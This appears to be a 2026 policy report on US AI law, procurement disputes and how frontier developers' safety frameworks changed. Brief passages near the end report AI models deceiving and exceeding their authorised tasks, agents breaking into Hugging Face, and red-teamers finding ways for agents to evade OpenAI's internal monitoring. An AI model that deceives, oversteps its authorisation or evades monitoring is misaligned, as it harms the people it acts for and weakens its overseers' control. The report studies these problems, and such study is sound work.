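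Anthropic's argument about hostility is strong. People do not ordinarily say that a supplier is sabotaging or manipulating its product when it openly states its limits in a contract. Endrias and Rozenshtein made the same argument about the defence statute in March, and Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But the 2018 act's phrase "any person" is easier to apply to an American company than the defence statute's "adversary", which may partly explain why the two courts disagreed.

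### Contracts that require safety

Agencies could use the same purchasing power to make developers adopt safer practices. They could buy only from companies that let CAISI test each new model before release, protect their weights from skilled thieves, or report every time a model escapes a test environment. Officials could write these conditions into ordinary contracts without a supply-chain designation.

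The US government already sets conditions on the technology it buys. Under a programme called FedRAMP, cloud companies must meet common security standards before most federal agencies can use their services. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A president could also make safety testing a condition of purchase.

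Katsas's reasoning would help such a president in court. A developer that lost its contracts for refusing a safety test might complain that the government was punishing it for its views on regulation. The government could answer, as it did against Anthropic, that the company had refused an essential term of the contract.

The value of a contract limits how much a buyer can demand. It makes sense for a developer to spend $20 million on tests to keep a $200 million contract, but not to accept a month's delay that costs $417 million, the figure in the earlier example of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. The contract equals 0.4% of that company's annual revenue. Anthropic gave up a contract of that size rather than drop two restrictions, so a developer that cares strongly about an issue can refuse a buyer's demands, whether to add safeguards or to remove them.

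A government also needs less cooperation from developers to remove a limit than to impose one. The Pentagon needed only one good supplier willing to accept its terms, and several companies were competing for the work. An agency that requires safety practices must turn away every developer that refuses them, perhaps including the one with the best model, which is difficult for a military that fears falling behind China.

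The dispute may also discourage developers from adopting their own safeguards. The D.C. Circuit described Claude's training against helping with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as one of the restrictions Anthropic builds in. The court did not object to that restriction, but officials could use its reasoning to treat other built-in limits as security risks. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

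Congress could reduce that danger by barring agencies from excluding a developer merely for following its published safety framework. The Pentagon could still decline to buy an unsuitable product without labeling the supplier a threat. Without such a rule, government purchasing is an unreliable way to promote safety, because each administration can rewrite the contracts.

### Before anyone is hurt

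Suppose a developer tells the public that it tests every model for help with biological weapons, then secretly skips the test and releases a new model. No one has misused the model yet. Some older laws would let a government act at this point:

| Tool | Could it be used now? |
|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | Yes, because the company's public statement was false |
| Public nuisance | Perhaps, if a judge accepts that the untested model threatens the public |
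| Private injury suit | No, because nobody has an injury |
| Online safety law | Probably not, because there is no illegal content |
| Government contract | Only if the contract required the test |
| Defense Production Act | It could support a demand for information, as it did under Biden |

Officials would still have to find out about the skipped test, perhaps from press interviews or documents in another lawsuit, which gave Florida some of its evidence.

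A consumer protection case against a developer that skipped a safety test is much weaker if the developer never promised to run it, because there is no false statement to attack. Consumer law alone can therefore encourage a cautious company to promise less. California's SB 53 partly corrects this by making large developers publish safety frameworks. Florida has no frontier AI law of its own, but its attorney general could sue a company that misled Floridians about following the framework California requires.

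## Whether developers have changed their practices

New laws have changed what frontier developers write in their safety frameworks. There is much less public evidence that the laws have made companies test more thoroughly or delay a release. The leading developers published frameworks before any law required them. In 2026 they loosened some of their earlier promises, but they also gave outside evaluators access, which no American statute required.

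### How to tell whether a law caused a change

A developer that starts a new test the month after a law takes effect may have planned it a year earlier. Three comparisons can help to separate the law's influence from other causes, though each has a weakness:

- Before and after a deadline: a sudden change at the deadline points to the law. But companies prepare early. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Puzzle Over California AI Safety Rules* (2025) described them working out what to disclose, and how to protect trade secrets, seven weeks before California's SB 53 took effect.
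- Companies covered and not covered: if only the covered companies improve, a general trend such as better testing tools cannot be the reason. But the new laws cover nearly every leading developer outside China, so few similar companies remain for comparison.
- Required and unrequired practices: if a company improves only what the law names, the law is the likely cause. But CSIS found that the state bills that passed mirror what the industry already did, so a company could comply without changing much.

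### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 show what developers did when breaking them risked only their reputations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

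The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual company results fit the lower figure.

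A zero means only that a company published no evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some high scores also mean little, because companies that made no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on watermarking them. The study has no earlier scores for comparison, so it cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they did differently because of a commitment.

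At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. The other eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had broken their promise, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

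For *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version he could find of the twelve frameworks. Their publication dates suggest that a voluntary deadline can work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit began. Seven other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs between February 3 and 17, 2025, around the Paris summit, which the signatories had accepted as their deadline. All ten companies published more than ten months before SB 53 took effect.

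### The frameworks after California's deadline

By January 1, 2026, the main American developers each had a public framework. Just before that deadline, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19 and xAI replaced its framework on December 30. The section on revisions in Anthropic's document follows SB 53 almost word for word, according to Zhu, so the law is the obvious cause. Other companies may have posted shorter compliance pages that Zhu's collection does not include.

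Five of the developers then revised their main frameworks in the first half of 2026. Zhu traced each promise from one version to the next and recorded whether the company had strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document:

| Developer | Framework in force on January 1, 2026 | Revision | Promises weakened, removed or moved | Promises strengthened or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
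| Anthropic | May 2025 | February 2026 | 56 | 30 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | February 2026 | 9 | 12 |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 | 11 | 70 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | April 2026 | 6 | 21 |
| xAI | December 2025 | June 2026 | 24 | 20 |

OpenAI kept its April 2025 framework and added a separate governance document in May 2026. Amazon's and Nvidia's frameworks still dated from February 2025.

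Across all the revisions Zhu traced since 2023, companies weakened, removed or moved 75% of the existing promises that they changed in substance. That share was 78% before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. When new promises are also counted, the share of changes that made a framework more demanding rose from 43% before the law took effect to 59% afterwards, but only to 48% if Meta's long new document is excluded. The frameworks have grown since the law took effect, but there is no clear sign that companies have become less willing to weaken old promises.

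The count also has weaknesses. Claude, Anthropic's AI, helped classify the promises, and although Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, no second person reviewed them independently. xAI's December 30 revision counts as "before" the law, although xAI probably made it because of the law.

The topics that companies added to their safety documents are better evidence of legal influence. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale, while the American state laws do not. Google DeepMind has added manipulation to its framework, and Anthropic added risk levels for it to its compliance document in March 2026. Both companies had signed the code. They might have added manipulation without it, but the match with a specific European requirement makes that less likely.

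Legal requirements can also lower a company's standards. In February 2026, Microsoft went from promising to discuss improvements to its framework every six months to promising to do so every twelve. It wrote in its list of changes that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Its earlier promise was stricter than the EU code and SB 53, which both call for yearly reviews.

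xAI's revision of June 2026 made its framework harder to check. The company had promised to release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This was a generous limit, but anyone who ran the test could tell whether a model met it. The new version promises only to apply "acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, which resembles the language of the EU code.

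Zhu found no explanation from xAI for the June revision or any earlier one, although SB 53 now requires a justification for material changes. He does not accuse the company of breaking the law, and it may have published a justification somewhere he did not look. When companies did explain their revisions, readers of the explanations could not have identified 60% of the changes made before 2026 or 67% of those made afterwards. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change, because a general justification can leave out the promises a company has weakened.

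### How good the frameworks are

A company can publish everything the law requires and still have a poor safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits.

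The scores are low partly because the field is young, whereas aviation had decades to develop its methods. But the frameworks also scored well below the 54% that a company would have earned by copying the industry's best existing practice on every criterion.

Those scores describe the frameworks just before SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, allow a comparison over time. For each edition, a panel of experts graded companies on public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey, with overall scores running from 0 to 4.3. Of the six subjects graded, the written framework and the risk assessments that the company carried out are especially relevant here.

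| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Framework grade | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ to B- | B to C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+, unchanged | B to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ to C | C+, unchanged |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ to C- | D to D+ |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ to D | D to D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D-, unchanged | D+ to F |
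| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F to D- | D to F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F, unchanged | D to F |

The three Chinese companies at the bottom of the table can serve as a rough comparison group, because the new American and European laws put less pressure on them. The effect of the laws would then be

average change for the American companies − average change for the Chinese companies = −0.08 − (−0.30) = 0.22.

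American companies' scores fell by about a fifth of a grade less than the other companies' scores, and on this measure that difference is the effect of the laws. But the result is fragile. The institute added two indicators on safety incidents and military use to the July edition, and a new member joined the panel. The two groups also differ in many ways besides the law. With only eight companies, one bad result such as DeepSeek's can account for much of the difference.

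The grades for individual subjects also give little evidence of a large effect. SB 53 deals most directly with frameworks, but only two of the five American companies improved on that subject, while two got worse and one stayed the same. For risk assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+. The panel may have raised its expectations as the models became more capable, so the lower grades do not prove that either company tested less.

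Mistral is based in the EU and signed the code of practice, but it came last with 0.33 when the Future of Life Institute first graded it in July. The institute faults it for having no published framework. The code lets a company give its framework to the AI Office without publishing all of it, so Mistral may have one that the panel could not see. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

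The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, two months before the European Commission could fine developers, so the scores don't measure the effect of those fines.

### Accusations that OpenAI broke its own framework

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework could expect bad publicity. SB 53 made breaking the framework a possible violation of California law, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of violating the law.

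The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project says that OpenAI's framework then called for safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that the company released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point, and had explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model.

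OpenAI's argument has two weak points. The company admits that it has no definitive test of whether a model can work alone for long periods, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. It also explained the disputed rule only when it released the model that the rule might have held back. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

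Seven months later, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to settle, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

No court has ruled on either accusation. The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating the first. SB 53 has at least given outsiders a legal argument when a company seems to ignore its own rules.

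### A weaker pledge to pause

Anthropic's most important change of 2026 went in the opposite direction from the new laws. It had pledged to stop training any model that became too capable for its existing security, whatever its competitors did. On February 24, it replaced that with a pledge to delay a dangerous model if it was clearly ahead of its rivals, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic said it wanted commitments it could realistically keep on its own, and that the whole industry would have to deal with the remaining risks together.

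Competition explains this change better than legal exposure does, though Anthropic may have wanted to reduce its exposure, since it made the change 54 days after broken promises became possible violations under SB 53. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added a similar consideration in September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Meta has also weakened its pledge, and the institute's reviewers called the trend a "moving goalpost".

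SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic's change, because it lets companies weaken their own frameworks. A rule requiring every developer to pause at the same point would remove the fear of falling behind rivals, but no American law in force contains one.

### A shelved model and outside evaluators

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

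No law specifies the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but legal pressure may still have influenced OpenAI's decision to delay its release. By September, several states had sent the company letters or subpoenas about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Releasing a model it knew was more deceptive would have given prosecutors strong evidence against it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons mattered most.

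Both companies also gave outsiders access that autumn. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that tracks safety frameworks and tests models, had received access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

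Outside scrutiny has already changed one practice. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is better evidence of change than a new framework would be, because the researchers identified a specific gap and the company closed it.

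American law did not directly cause these outside evaluations, because Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Governments may still have encouraged them. The EU code normally requires signatories to use independent evaluators, and both companies had promised the White House an outside check on September 29. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can later withdraw their access.

### Investors, customers and campaigners

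Anthropic's decision to admit METR shows how hard it is to isolate one cause. The company announced it 16 days after signing the White House accord, one day after the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents, and 11 days before it began pitching its shares to investors. The commission's demand came too late to explain an arrangement that must have taken weeks to negotiate. The accord, the share sale, and embarrassment over the summer's break-ins are all plausible causes.

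Investors want to avoid lawsuits and scandals, but they also want growth. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The statement criticised Anthropic for racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and the organisers also cited its weaker pledge to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. The statement did not deter investors, and the shares rose 17% on their first day. After only a few weeks, it is too early to judge whether the campaign will influence the company.

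Public scorecards are another form of pressure. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He pointed out that five of the nine companies had answered it, though few had wanted to at first. But Tegmark was describing his own project, and xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not answer this one.

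The best-documented demand from a large customer came from the Pentagon, which wanted fewer restrictions, although customers could also demand more safety. Lawsuits have a better record of getting developers to improve safety, mainly on harm to individual users.

The companies' own beliefs also affect their practices. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, when no law required one and no competitor had done the same. But beliefs are often hard to separate from self-interest. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect the company's lead by hindering its competitors.

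### What nobody outside has measured

The practices that matter most for preventing a disaster are the hardest to see. No public study has measured whether laws have led developers to spend more hours testing each model, protect their weights better or fix more problems before release. The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies on how much they spend to protect model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

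Regulators have some of the missing evidence in the model reports sent to the AI Office and the summaries of internal risks sent to California. Officials could publish combined figures, such as how many tests companies ran per model, how often the results delayed a launch and for how long. If the figures covered enough companies, they would not reveal any company's secrets.

Researchers could get better evidence from the coming Illinois audits by recording during 2027 how often each company departs from its own framework, then comparing those figures with the auditors' findings. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to collect the 2027 figures, if the companies let them publish the results.
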